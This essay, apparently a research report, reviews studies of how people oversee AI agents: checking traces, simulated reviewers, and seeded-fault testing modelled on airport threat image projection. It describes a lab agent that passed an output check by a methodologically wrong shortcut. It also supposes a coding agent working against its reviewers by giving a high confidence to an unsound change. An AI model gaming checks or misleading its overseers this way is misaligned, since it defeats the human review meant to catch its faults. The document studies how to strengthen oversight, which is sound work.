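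Suppose the coding agent writes a function that splits a restaurant bill, and the function loses a penny whenever the total doesn't divide evenly. Three developers approve it. The first runs the company's standard tests and stops when they pass. The second tries her own examples, but they all happen to divide evenly. The third splits £10 between three people, gets a total of £9.99 and decides that this must be intended. A trial would record three misses, but a close study would show that the first developer needs to know what the tests leave out, the second needs help choosing examples, and the third needs a clearer statement of what the function should do. Dissanayake and colleagues found all three kinds of breakdown when they traced how their programmers handled hidden faults.

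Researchers combine several records because each has gaps. Screen recordings and action logs show what a reviewer did, but a quiet spell in the log could mean the reviewer was reading carefully or was watching YouTube while the agent worked, as one of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees admitted doing. Think-aloud protocols, in which reviewers say what they are thinking as they work, fill some of the gaps, but talking takes time and may make people more careful than usual. Interviews afterwards depend on what people noticed, and several interviewees in the same study didn't realize they weren't paying attention until the AI's output was visibly wrong.

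The researchers then label passages in the transcripts and group the labels into themes, and people disagree on this task too. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), two researchers analysed interviews with 17 developers who use coding agents. At first, one saw the developers' shortcuts as risky and the other saw them as a way of coping. They went back to the transcripts and settled on calling the shortcuts "imperfect-yet-necessary". Dissanayake and colleagues had a second person label about a quarter of their data, and the two labellers agreed 75% of the time.

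### Checking a web agent's answers

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an AI agent that operates a web browser and records its steps as text and screenshots, called a trace.

In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves and thought aloud. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated one. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive.

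The researchers then tried three ways of summarizing the trace, using tasks that the agent had already finished. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a "citation" display explained the answer with links to evidence, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. Each figure comes from 23 judgements of only two wrong answers, and each display had its own tasks, so the flowchart may have scored lowest because its tasks were harder.

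Participants' explanations of their mistakes are more informative than these percentages. Half of the participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". An agent can carry out a step of a sensible plan badly, and a summary of the steps can hide this.

For the third study, the team built a new display around the specification and linked each item to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new people each judged eight answers, half with this display and half with the ordinary one. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the ordinary one. The averages in the paper imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the difference in accuracy came from two right answers that people rejected when using the ordinary one.

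The new display did seem to change how people worked. When they caught an error, they took 230 seconds on average instead of 271. When they missed one, their confidence was 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge the study's low power and report wide margins of error. The range for the time saving includes zero, and the range for the extra confidence only just excludes it. The unchanged catch rate of 13 out of 24 is also compatible with a true gain or loss of 20 percentage points.

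The researchers added a green tick to the display by hand beside each requirement that the agent reported meeting, even when the report was wrong. They suspect that the ticks made people overconfident. This is plausible, and a further study could test it by removing the ticks. The second study had pointed to a sensible fix, but the third gave no sign that it helped people catch more errors and some evidence that it made them more confident when they were wrong.

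### A right answer by the wrong method

In laboratory tasks, the researchers already know what the errors are. To see unplanned errors, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology lab where scientists were testing AI agents on ordinary research tasks. Data & Society, a research institute, published the study, *The Oversight Fallacy*, which draws on fieldnotes from October to December 2025.

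One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted error, and the agent would have passed if the team had checked only its output. The team found the shortcut by reviewing how the agent had reached its answer, which was "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

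Another task was to label the moments when a fly's leg was on the ground. Ryo (a pseudonym), the lead researcher, had a quick way to check the data. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so their curves on a graph should too. But one of the two programming languages numbers the first video frame 0 and the other numbers it 1. If the agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label is off by one frame. The curves still alternate, so a reviewer could do this check properly and miss the error.

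The team also argued about how much guidance to give the agent. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a detailed prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test. Telling developers which kinds of fault to look for could cause the same problem in an oversight trial.

Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight requires knowledge of the system, observation of what it does, control over it and timely intervention. Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is no use to someone who can't tell that anything is wrong. The fruit fly case suggests that the software company could include, in its seeded testing, changes that give the right result for a bad reason, such as one that passes a test because the expected answer is written into the code.

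However, fieldwork of this kind can only describe errors that someone eventually found. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues knew which answers were wrong, so they could count the errors that reviewers missed. Passi and Singh had to rely on what the scientists noticed, and they give no rate for either failure.

### How often it happens, and where

A study of 12 people will probably reveal a common failure. If one reviewer in five is prone to it, there is a 93% chance that at least one of the 12 will be. The chance falls to 46% for a failure that affects one reviewer in 20, and to 11% for one in 100. Even when a failure appears, 12 people are too few to estimate its frequency precisely. If 3 of the 12 show it, the true share could be from about 5% to 57%. These figures assume that the participants are a random sample of reviewers, which people from one technology firm are not.

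Researchers can follow a small study with a larger one to measure how common a behavior is. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers and found that they often treated passing tests as proof that code was correct, judged the agent's work by its plan, skimmed, or trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company, and the paper doesn't claim that its findings are fully general. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) drew on those interviews for a survey of 203 developers about a related lapse, letting an agent run commands or read files without looking closely at the request. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

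That figure is more useful than a remark from one interview, but the respondents were not a random sample, and they were describing their own habits. The survey also can't show whether any of these approvals let something harmful through.

Defenders of small studies can reply that a precise average from the wrong setting is no more useful than a rough one. The table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* supports them. In one study, novices were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks with AI, while a trial with mid-2025 models found no uplift on its main outcome and only a modest benefit at intermediate stages. The studies differed in several ways, but recruiting more people for the first would not have brought its result closer to the second's. Similarly, a large trial in which developers review ten-line functions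 would provide little evidence of how they review a change that affects 40 files.

A small study can still be unrealistic. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had people check answers to tasks that someone else had chosen, with about five minutes for each answer. A company can run a trial of any size on its developers' real work or on toy problems, so it has to get both the setting and the size right.

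The software company could reasonably act on a close study alone when a change is easy to make and reverse, such as adding a new kind of seeded fault or telling reviewers what the standard tests leave out. A close study can also disprove a manager's claim that anyone competent would spot a particular fault, since one careful reviewer missing it is enough. But the company needs a trial, preferably one along the lines of *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, for decisions that depend on how often reviewers fail, such as whether to cut review time or drop a second reviewer, and what detection rate to report to a regulator.

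Before a trial, a close study can also help decide what to measure. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 people before designing their experiment. Interviewees said they often judged an agent's work by whether it appeared to run, so the researchers chose to compare hidden faults with visible ones. After a trial, a close study can explain a disappointing result. If it suggests an expensive repair, the company should test the repair too, since the linked checklist also looked like a clear improvement until 12 people used it.

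## Simulated reviewers in place of people

The software company can think of far more repairs than it could test on its staff. Suppose it can change five things about a review: the time allowed, the AI aid, the order of the items, the wording of the instructions and the rule for escalating. With four options for each, there are 1,024 arrangements. Collecting 400 human judgements on every arrangement would cost over $7 million at the $17.50 per question that Recchia and colleagues paid.

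A simulated reviewer could get through all 1,024 for a small fraction of that. The company can reset a language model before every judgement, so it could also use the same bugs under every arrangement and rerun the whole study when the coding agent changes. It would then need to test only the most promising arrangements with people.

### Language models as stand-ins

Researchers who study debate adopted simulated judges early. In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge who may know less than either of them picks one. Researchers hope that people could use debate to supervise AI more capable than themselves. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, replaced the human judges with weaker language models "to reduce cost and enable faster iteration speed". The gap between a weak judge and a strong debater represents the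 gap between a person and a more capable AI.

In the basic experiment, two copies of a strong model argued about a question for three rounds, and a weaker model, the judge, read the transcript and chose an answer. The researchers compared this with the judge answering alone and with the judge questioning a single adviser that defended the wrong answer half the time. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks and made about five million calls to the models. The judge did better with debate than with the single adviser on every task. It did clearly better with debate than alone only when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see.

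Kenton and colleagues then cut the debate to one round, changed whether the debaters spoke in turn, and told the judge to reason before deciding. None of these changes helped, and reasoning first tended to lower accuracy, if it had any effect. With human judges, each change would have required another trial.

Later work shows how such a search can produce a specific design. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to coding problems and logic puzzles, with and without an AI critic. In three of the five pairings of models, the critic reduced the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge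 tended to summarize the critic's claims without checking them. Before buying an AI aid, the software company could ask whether the aid spots faults better than the company's developers do, and whether the developers check what it tells them.

People may not react like these judges, and Kenton and colleagues list the lack of human judges among their study's limits. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate made human judges more accurate but had mixed effects on weaker models.

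### Personas and digital twins

Unlike a weaker model used as a judge, a persona is meant to resemble a type of person. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which the researcher gives a language model background characteristics such as age and education, describes the situation, and asks how this kind of person would respond. The company could write a few hundred profiles to match its staff, varying their experience and how many changes they have already reviewed that day, and have the model accept or reject each change as each of them. It would get an average and a spread between reviewers, although several studies have found that simulated answers vary less than real ones.

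Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, gave model judges personas that imitated the demographics and COVID-19 beliefs of human judges. After a debate, the judges decided whether claims about the disease were true. Those with personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people and 69.8% for model judges without personas. Rahman and colleagues see this as a sign that such judges could help supervise AI. As a prediction of human accuracy, however, 78.5% is about 8 points too high, and the judges without personas gave a better estimate of the average.

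A digital twin is a model built from one person's past answers. To make one of the first developer, the company would give a language model 150 of her 200 verdicts, with her comments, and have it predict the other 50. Researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. If the twin matches 72% of her verdicts, and she repeats 90% of them when she sees the same items again, the twin scores 80%. But the company wants to know what she will miss. She missed only 20 faults in the morning test, so the twin would have at most 20 misses to learn from, and they may not have much in common.

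### A formula for a tiring reviewer

None of these models gets tired unless someone tells it to act tired. A formula can build fatigue in directly. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, wanted to train a system, called FALCON, to decide which cases an AI should handle and which it should pass to a person. Earlier systems of this kind assumed that the person was equally reliable all day. Zhang and colleagues instead made accuracy depend on ρ, the number of cases the person has handled so far:

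- during the warm-up: accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (ρ/length of warm-up)²
- after it: accuracy = floor + (peak − floor)/(1 + exp[k(ρ − midpoint)])

The midpoint is the case around which accuracy falls fastest, and k sets how steep the fall is. Suppose a reviewer starts at 85%, peaks at 95% on her fifth case and has a floor of 65%, with a midpoint of 40 and k = 0.1. These values all lie within the ranges Zhang and colleagues used for one of their medical image sets. Her accuracy is 91% on the 20th case, 80% on the 40th and 69% on the 60th. For each case, the program draws a random number to decide whether she gets it right.

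The company could use this to plan its shifts. If the reviewer handles 100 cases in a row, she averages about 77%, but two such reviewers with 50 cases each would average about 87%. Zhang and colleagues trained FALCON on many random versions of the curve so it could cope with reviewers it hadn't met. On a standard set of photographs, it averaged 74.0% accuracy across all the ways of dividing the work between AI and person, compared with 71.0% for the best earlier method.

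The result depends on how accurate the curve is. Zhang and colleagues compared theirs with one published set of radiology results and ran no human study. Their formula treats every case as equally tiring and ignores breaks within a session. It also has a jump between its two parts. With k = 0.05 and a midpoint of 25, which are also within their ranges, the reviewer in the example drops from 95% on her fifth case to 87% on her sixth.

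The way the formula produces errors is a bigger problem for oversight. With only two options, such as accept and reject, the formula makes a tired reviewer as likely to reject a sound item as to miss a faulty one. Her decline is therefore entirely a loss of sensitivity. She never simply becomes more reluctant to reject, which is the explanation Skinner and Giesbrecht thought vigilance researchers had overlooked. A company could use separate curves for faulty and sound items, but it would need to measure both.

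### Proofs about a modelled reviewer

Engineers in aviation and other safety-critical fields also model people because some failures are too rare to show up in a trial. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, mention an estimate that a self-driving car would need billions of miles of realistic driving before anyone could be confident in its safety record. They distinguish models that engineers can run from models that engineers can prove things about.

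The models that engineers run include cognitive architectures, programs that imitate how people perceive, remember and decide. Some are based on the theory that people have separate capacities for seeing and hearing. A simulated reviewer based on this theory might notice a spoken warning while reading code but miss the same warning shown as text on a second screen. Each run covers one scenario, so engineers learn only about the scenarios they think to try.

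A proof covers every situation that the model allows. The company would describe the reviewer, the coding agent and the queue of changes each as a small machine with a few states and rules for moving between them. The reviewer's states might be free, reading and overloaded. A program called a model checker then follows every possible sequence of events. Suppose a change goes live automatically if nobody opens it within an hour. The checker might find that when three urgent changes arrive while the reviewer is busy with a long one, the third goes live unread, even if this never happens in a trial lasting months.

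This is a good way to find faults in the rules that connect the team's members, but we can learn little from it about whether a reviewer who opens the change will notice the bug. Wang and Pinto point out that states like boredom and trust are hard to define precisely or measure directly. A proof that assumes a reviewer becomes "overloaded" after exactly four changes may not hold for a real person.

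### Simulate to choose, then test people

Hullman and colleagues distinguish three ways to use simulated participants, which differ in how much they depend on the simulation's accuracy. The one that depends least on accuracy is to simulate many designs and then test the best few on people.

For some purposes at this stage, the simulation hardly needs to be realistic. Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, built a tool that runs a draft study on 50 personas and analyzes the model's reasoning before each answer. In one example, a survey asked how often people had encountered content made with AI. Personas who knew little about AI answered "rarely" because they doubted they would recognize it, while those who knew more answered "often". The answers therefore mixed exposure to AI content with the ability to recognize it, which would make the question a bad one even if no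 real person resembled the personas. Twelve researchers found the tool useful when they tried it on their own studies, and Hazra and colleagues don't offer it as a replacement for human participants. The software company could use it to discover, for instance, that half its personas think "reject faulty changes" includes badly named variables.

Ranking the 1,024 arrangements is riskier. Suppose people would do equally well under all of them, but the simulation's errors vary across arrangements with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best-looking arrangement would still seem about 16 points better than average, because it has the most favorable of the 1,024 errors. Rerunning the simulation wouldn't help, because these errors are lasting differences between the model and people that would recur in every run.

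If the simulation ranks a poor arrangement first, the company will find out in the human trial that follows, having wasted one trial. It won't find out that the simulation ranked a good arrangement near the bottom, because nobody will test that arrangement with people. The company could guard against this by adding a few randomly chosen arrangements to the human trial.

### Validate once, then substitute

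A bolder plan is to compare the simulation with people on one set of tasks and, if the results agree closely enough, use the simulation alone from then on. Only this plan, of the three, would make human trials mostly unnecessary, but Hullman and colleagues think it can't support firm conclusions.

One of their reasons is that the model may have been trained on the test material. If the company takes its seeded bugs from public code, the training data may include the fixes too. The model could then match expert developers on those bugs but do much worse on new ones.

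Their other reason is that a simulated reviewer's errors can depend on the condition being tested, which would be a problem even if the model had never seen the bugs. Suppose developers catch 70% of faults both with and without a new AI aid, and the simulated reviewer catches 72% without it and 78% with it. The simulation shows a 6-point benefit that doesn't exist, even though both figures are close to the truth and a check of overall agreement might look excellent. Hullman and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a model labelled 90% of items correctly, but a standard analysis of its labels had a bias of about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

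Replacing human reviewers with a simulation is easier to defend when the simulation only triggers further checks. The company could run its simulated reviewer on every update to the coding agent and call in developers whenever the detection rate fell sharply. A false alarm would waste some of their time. The greater danger is that the simulation misses a problem and no one is called in, so the company would still need regular human tests.

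### Correcting the simulation with paired judgements

In statistical calibration, the researcher assumes from the start that the simulation is wrong, and uses people to measure how wrong. Suppose the simulated reviewer judges 5,000 faulty changes and catches 82%. Developers and the simulation both judge another 200, chosen at random from the same pool. On this paired set, the developers catch 68% and the simulation catches 80%. The estimate for people on the whole pool is:

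simulated mean on the large set + (human mean − simulated mean on the paired set)
= 82% + (68% − 80%) = 70%

If the simulation catches too many faults, the excess raises the first term and lowers the bracket by the same amount on average, so it cancels out however large it is. The sum can also be written as 68% + (82% − 80%). In this form, the developers' own score is the starting point, and the simulation only adjusts it because the 200 paired faults appear to have been slightly harder than the rest.

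How far to trust that hint depends on how well the simulation predicts which faults people catch. Hullman and colleagues therefore describe a version with a weight, λ:

estimate = human mean − λ × (simulated mean on the paired set − simulated mean on the large set)

With λ = 1 this is the sum above, and with λ = 0 it ignores the simulation. To find the best weight, let n be the number of paired judgements, let σ_H and σ_S be the standard deviations of the human and simulated answers, and let r be the correlation between them. If simulated data are unlimited, the simulated mean on the large set has no sampling error, and the variance of the estimate is:

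(σ_H² − 2λrσ_Hσ_S + λ²σ_S²)/n

This variance is smallest when λ = rσ_H/σ_S, where it equals σ_H²(1 − r²)/n. Human judgements alone would give σ_H²/n. However many simulated judgements the company adds, the n human judgements therefore become at most as informative as n/(1 − r²) human judgements alone. The table shows what this means for 200 paired judgements. Its last column assumes that human and simulated answers are equally spread out (σ_H = σ_S).

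| Correlation (r) | Largest possible gain | What 200 human judgements are worth, best weight | What they are worth with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% | 220 | 143 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 267 | 200 |
| 0.8 | 178% | 556 | 500 |
| 0.9 | 426% | 1,053 | 1,000 |

The unweighted sum is easier to explain, but below a correlation of 0.5 it's worse than throwing the simulation away.

Gains in practice have been near the top row. Hullman and colleagues report a study that combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The result was at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions alone would have been. That is a gain of about 13%, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.35. Another team gained up to 14% on two large surveys. A 14% gain would have saved Recchia and colleagues about $11,000 of the $89,000 they paid their freelancers, minus the cost of building the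 simulation.

Better models will raise the correlation, but human inconsistency limits how high it can go. In the earlier trial example, a single catch-or-miss judgement had a variance of 0.21, of which 0.04 came from the difficulty of the case. A simulation that predicted every case's difficulty perfectly but had no information about individual reviewers would have an r² of only 0.04/0.21 = 0.19, making it worth at most 24% more human judgements. That figure assumes that each judgement comes from a different developer. When 10 developers all judge the same 40 faults, the perfect simulation would reduce the standard error from 6.0 points to 5.1. It can correct for an unusually hard set of faults, but not for an unusually good group of developers.

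The paired judgements must also come from the people, tasks and hours the company wants to study. Suppose the company collects its pairs in the morning, when the gap is −12 points, and uses them to estimate performance at the end of the day. If tired developers then catch only 56% of the paired faults while the simulation still catches 80%, the right estimate is 82% − 24% = 58%, but the company would report 70%. The same error occurs if students supply the pairs for senior engineers, or if the pairs contain only simple bugs. Researchers can sometimes correct it by reweighting the data when they know how the two groups differ, but not if they have no judgements from the end of the day.

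The company must also keep the paired judgements out of the simulation's training data, because a model trained on the developers' answers will show a smaller gap on those cases than on new ones. It also needs enough pairs to estimate the gap well, and that much human data may be sufficient without the simulation. Calibration makes most sense when human judgements are very expensive and the decision depends on a few points of precision.

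### Predicting untested arrangements from measured people

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, the economists Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) measured how people respond to an AI's stated confidence, then used the results to calculate how well people would do under arrangements that nobody had tried. This let them compare many arrangements without simulating reviewers.

The researchers recruited 1,501 people online for a fact-checking task and showed each of them 30 statements, along with an AI's probability that each statement was true. They had calibrated these probabilities so that about 70% of the statements marked 70% were true. Participants could search the web and earned a bonus for each correct answer. The results gave a curve, V(x), the chance that a person gets a statement right after seeing the probability x. At x = 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they knew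 or found information that the AI's probability didn't reflect. But when the probability was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had always chosen the answer the AI rated more likely.

This curve can be used to predict the accuracy of an arrangement. For example, suppose a traffic-light display tells people only whether a statement is probably false, uncertain or probably true. The AI's average probabilities in the three groups are 24%, 57% and 81%, for which the curve gives human accuracies of 73%, 64% and 79%. Weighting these by the number of statements in each group gives a predicted overall accuracy of 73.2%. If the AI decides some statements alone, the calculation uses the AI's expected accuracy for those.

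Agarwal and colleagues then tested five arrangements on about 2,000 new people.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy with new people |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
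| People decide everything and see the traffic light | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the AI's assessment | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 points, but some were easier than others. In the first two rows, more than half of the statements never reached a person, and the researchers calculated the accuracy on those. The third row repeats the arrangement that produced the curve. The last two rows are the best test. As predicted, people did about as well with the traffic light as with the AI's exact probability, and clearly worse without the AI's assessment.

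The method assumes that accuracy depends only on the stated probability, not on how the AI arrived at it or which statements received it. This assumption fails in the last row, where people who knew only that about 65% of the statements were true did better than the curve predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also a little easier for them.

Since the curve describes people, the researchers could combine it with a newer AI. In a 2026 revision, they estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol with web access would get 86.4% of the statements right by itself. The best arrangement would still send 13.9% of statements to people, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. They haven't tested this forecast on participants, and it assumes people would respond to a 60% from the new model exactly as they did to one from the old model.

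The software company could do something similar if its coding agent, or a separate checker, gave a probability that each change was sound. It would measure once how its developers review changes across the whole range of probabilities, then calculate what would happen if it automatically accepted every change above 95% or replaced the numbers with a traffic light. Unlike the fatigue formula, this curve comes from real reviewers doing the real task. But someone has to check the probabilities against the truth, and even a good record is no guarantee if the agent is working against its reviewers, because it could rate most changes accurately and still give a high probability to an unsound one.

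## Testing reviewers at work and planning for weak ones

The software company could run an excellent trial in March, hire three developers in April, update its coding agent in May and tighten everyone's deadlines in June. By July, the team and its working conditions would be too different for the March detection rate to describe them. Many airports avoid relying on a single early figure by continuing to test their baggage screeners during ordinary work and acting on the scores. A company that took the same view would also design its safeguard to work when a weaker reviewer is on duty.

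*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that tests before deployment can't cover everything an AI agent might do, because developers build agents to work out their own steps. Thorough tests of long tasks also cost more than most companies can afford. Trials of reviewers are similarly limited, because they cover only the faults that someone thought to plant. Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that most controlled studies of oversight also use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in their real work.

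### Fake guns in real bags

At many airports, software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray images of some real passengers' bags, a practice called threat image projection (TIP). The software chooses the object and its position at random, and typically adds one to between 1% and 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether it was a fake. If it was, she looks at the bag again without it. If it wasn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosive. She also gets a message when she misses a fake, as Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (2005).

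The system records every fake as a hit or a miss. European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum, and some airports reward or penalize screeners based on that rate. The fakes also give screeners practice and feedback they would otherwise rarely get. They make threats appear more often, which helps because people miss more of what they seldom see. The idea predates airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who discussed it in 1964 for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

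The software company could do the same with bugs. Unlike a fake gun on a screen, though, a planted bug is working code, so the company would need a way to stop the change from going live if the developer approves it.

TIP also doesn't show how often screeners raise false alarms. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied four years of records from an airport. The airport's system gave only total counts of the other bags that screeners rejected, and many of those bags broke an ordinary rule, such as the limit on liquids, so the researchers couldn't calculate a false-alarm rate. A screener could therefore score higher just by being more suspicious. The company can avoid this by recording every rejection of a sound change.

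### How many fakes it takes to score a screener

Buser and colleagues tested 728 screeners with a total of 1,199,838 fake threats to find out how many each person must see before her score reflects her ability more than the luck of which fakes she got. They measured this as reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between people. At a reliability of 0.7, the other 30% of the variance comes from luck.

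To estimate it, they split each screener's results at random into two halves and checked whether the people who did well on one half also did well on the other. They repeated the split 10,000 times. A standard formula, named after Spearman and Brown, predicts what happens to reliability when a test becomes k times as long:

new reliability = k × old reliability/(1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

The formula fitted the airport's records well. Under the formula, making a test four times as long raises its reliability from 0.7 to 2.8/3.1 = 0.90. The table shows how many fakes each screener needed to see in the first and last half-years of the study.

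| Reliability | Fakes needed, late 2015 | Fakes needed, early 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

Psychologists usually accept a reliability of 0.7 for comparing groups, but they want at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score affects someone's job. The average screener saw 345 fakes in six months, and in early 2019 no screener saw as many as 728.

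The numbers doubled because the screeners' scores rose and bunched together near the top, which made the screeners harder to tell apart. Buser and colleagues can't say whether the screeners had improved or had learned to recognize the fakes. Each type of machine had about 1,000 images, which showed about 250 objects from four angles each. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images a year. A screener who worked at the average pace for all four years would have seen nearly 2,800 fakes, so she probably saw most of the objects several times. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest fakes when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

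If the software company's developers differ as much as the running example assumes, testing each person on 20 randomly chosen faults would give a reliability of 0.7, and 75 would give 0.9. The airport needed far more fakes to tell its screeners apart because the spread between them was smaller, only about 5 or 6 points in late 2015, as its figures imply.

### When the fakes look fake

One objection is that reviewers learn to spot the test instead of the threat. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 X-ray images containing fake threats that had been shown at their airport. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario. In some, the fake object seemed to pass through something solid, such as the heel of a shoe. In interviews, screeners also described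 guns lying on top of a small purse, where a terrorist would not put one. The problem was mostly with loose items in trays, where 65% of the fakes were judged flawed or unrealistic, compared with 8% of those in bags.

The raters knew they were looking at fakes and had just spent an hour learning about the possible flaws, so they may have noticed more than a busy screener would. A gun in plain view might also be easy to catch even if it didn't look artificial. Either effect would make the hit rate too high.

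One way to check is with covert tests, in which people working for the airport hide real prohibited items in their luggage and try to get them past the screeners. Buser and colleagues compared the results of nearly 1,200 of these tests with the same screeners' TIP scores. The screeners found 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for the fakes, but those with better TIP scores also did better in the covert tests. A screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the item, which would mean a detection rate of about 85% instead of 79%. An earlier study found a modest correlation between TIP scores and covert test results in one set of data and none in another.

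TIP scores therefore seem useful for comparing screeners with each other or over time, but they seem to overestimate how many bombs screeners would stop. They also cover only the screener's button press, while a covert test can include the search that follows.

Feedback may also lead screeners who only meet threats through TIP to assume that a bag is safe once the machine shows that it contained no fake. A developer could make the same mistake if every fault she had found had been planted. Buser and colleagues think frequent covert tests would keep screeners expecting real threats.

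The company could copy this by having a colleague write a whole faulty change and send it through the coding agent's usual channel. Three such tests a year for each of 20 developers would give 60 results, enough to show whether the ordinary score on planted bugs overstated the team's performance by 15 points. The company could also show each developer a given planted bug only once, and compare how often developers catch new planted bugs with how often they catch older ones that colleagues may have discussed.

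None of this shows that the planted faults resemble what a hostile AI would do. Airports can X-ray real weapons, but the company may have no example of sabotage by its coding agent and has to rely on faults its red team invents.

### How long a decline can go unnoticed

Continual testing is supposed to show when a reviewer gets worse. The first developer normally catches 80% of seeded faults. If she reviews 100 changes a week and 3% of them contain a seeded fault, a rate within the range that airports use, the company records about three hits or misses a week.

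The simplest way to track her is to count her misses in each block of 25 seeded cases, which takes about eight weeks to complete, and investigate if there are nine or more. The table shows how this would work, assuming any decline begins at the start of a block.

| Her true detection rate | Chance of an alarm per block | Average time to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (no decline) | 5% | 178 weeks |
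| 70% | 32% | 26 weeks |
| 60% | 73% | 11 weeks |

If her detection rate fell to 60%, she would review over 1,100 changes before the company noticed. A drop to 70% would take half a year to notice. The company could set the alarm to go off after fewer misses, but that would cause more false alarms, and a staff of 20 would already produce five or six a year under the current rule. More elaborate running scores exist, but none could make up for having so few tests.

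Seeding 10% of the changes would reduce the 11 weeks to between three and four, but at twenty minutes per change it would take more than three hours of each developer's week. The company might reserve that rate for people it already has reason to worry about.

Seeded testing is slow to reveal a decline in one developer, but it reveals a decline across the whole team fairly quickly. Twenty developers together see 60 seeded faults a week. If an update to the coding agent lowered the team's detection rate from 70% to 60%, the drop would be 2.4 standard errors after two weeks and 3.4 after four.

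### Sixty cases without a miss

A reviewer with a perfect record may still miss some faults in future. If her true miss rate is p, her chance of catching all n faults is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%. After 60 faults and no misses, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of faults gives nearly the same answer.

To show that her miss rate is below 1%, a reviewer would have to catch 299 seeded cases in a row. At three seeded cases a week, that would take almost two years, during which the agent would probably change more than once. If she missed one, she would need 473 cases in total. After 60 cases with one miss, the upper bound on her miss rate is 7.7%.

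The calculation assumes that the cases are a random sample of the faults that matter and that nothing changes in the meantime. If 20 developers each caught three faults, the 4.9% bound applies only to the team's average. One of them could still miss half of all faults, since a developer who does would have a one-in-eight chance of catching all three of hers.

### Planning for a weak reviewer

A company could design its safeguard to work even with a reviewer at a low percentile, much as engineers design bridges for heavy lorries rather than average ones. If reviewers' true detection rates follow a bell curve around 70%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, one reviewer in ten has a rate below 51%.

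Suppose the coding agent makes five serious faults in every 1,000 changes, and the company can tolerate two going live. An average reviewer would let 1.5 through, a reviewer at the 10th percentile would let 2.5 through, and about a quarter of reviewers would let through more than two. To stay within the limit with a reviewer at the 10th percentile, the company would need either an agent that made no more than about four serious faults per 1,000 changes or another check after review.

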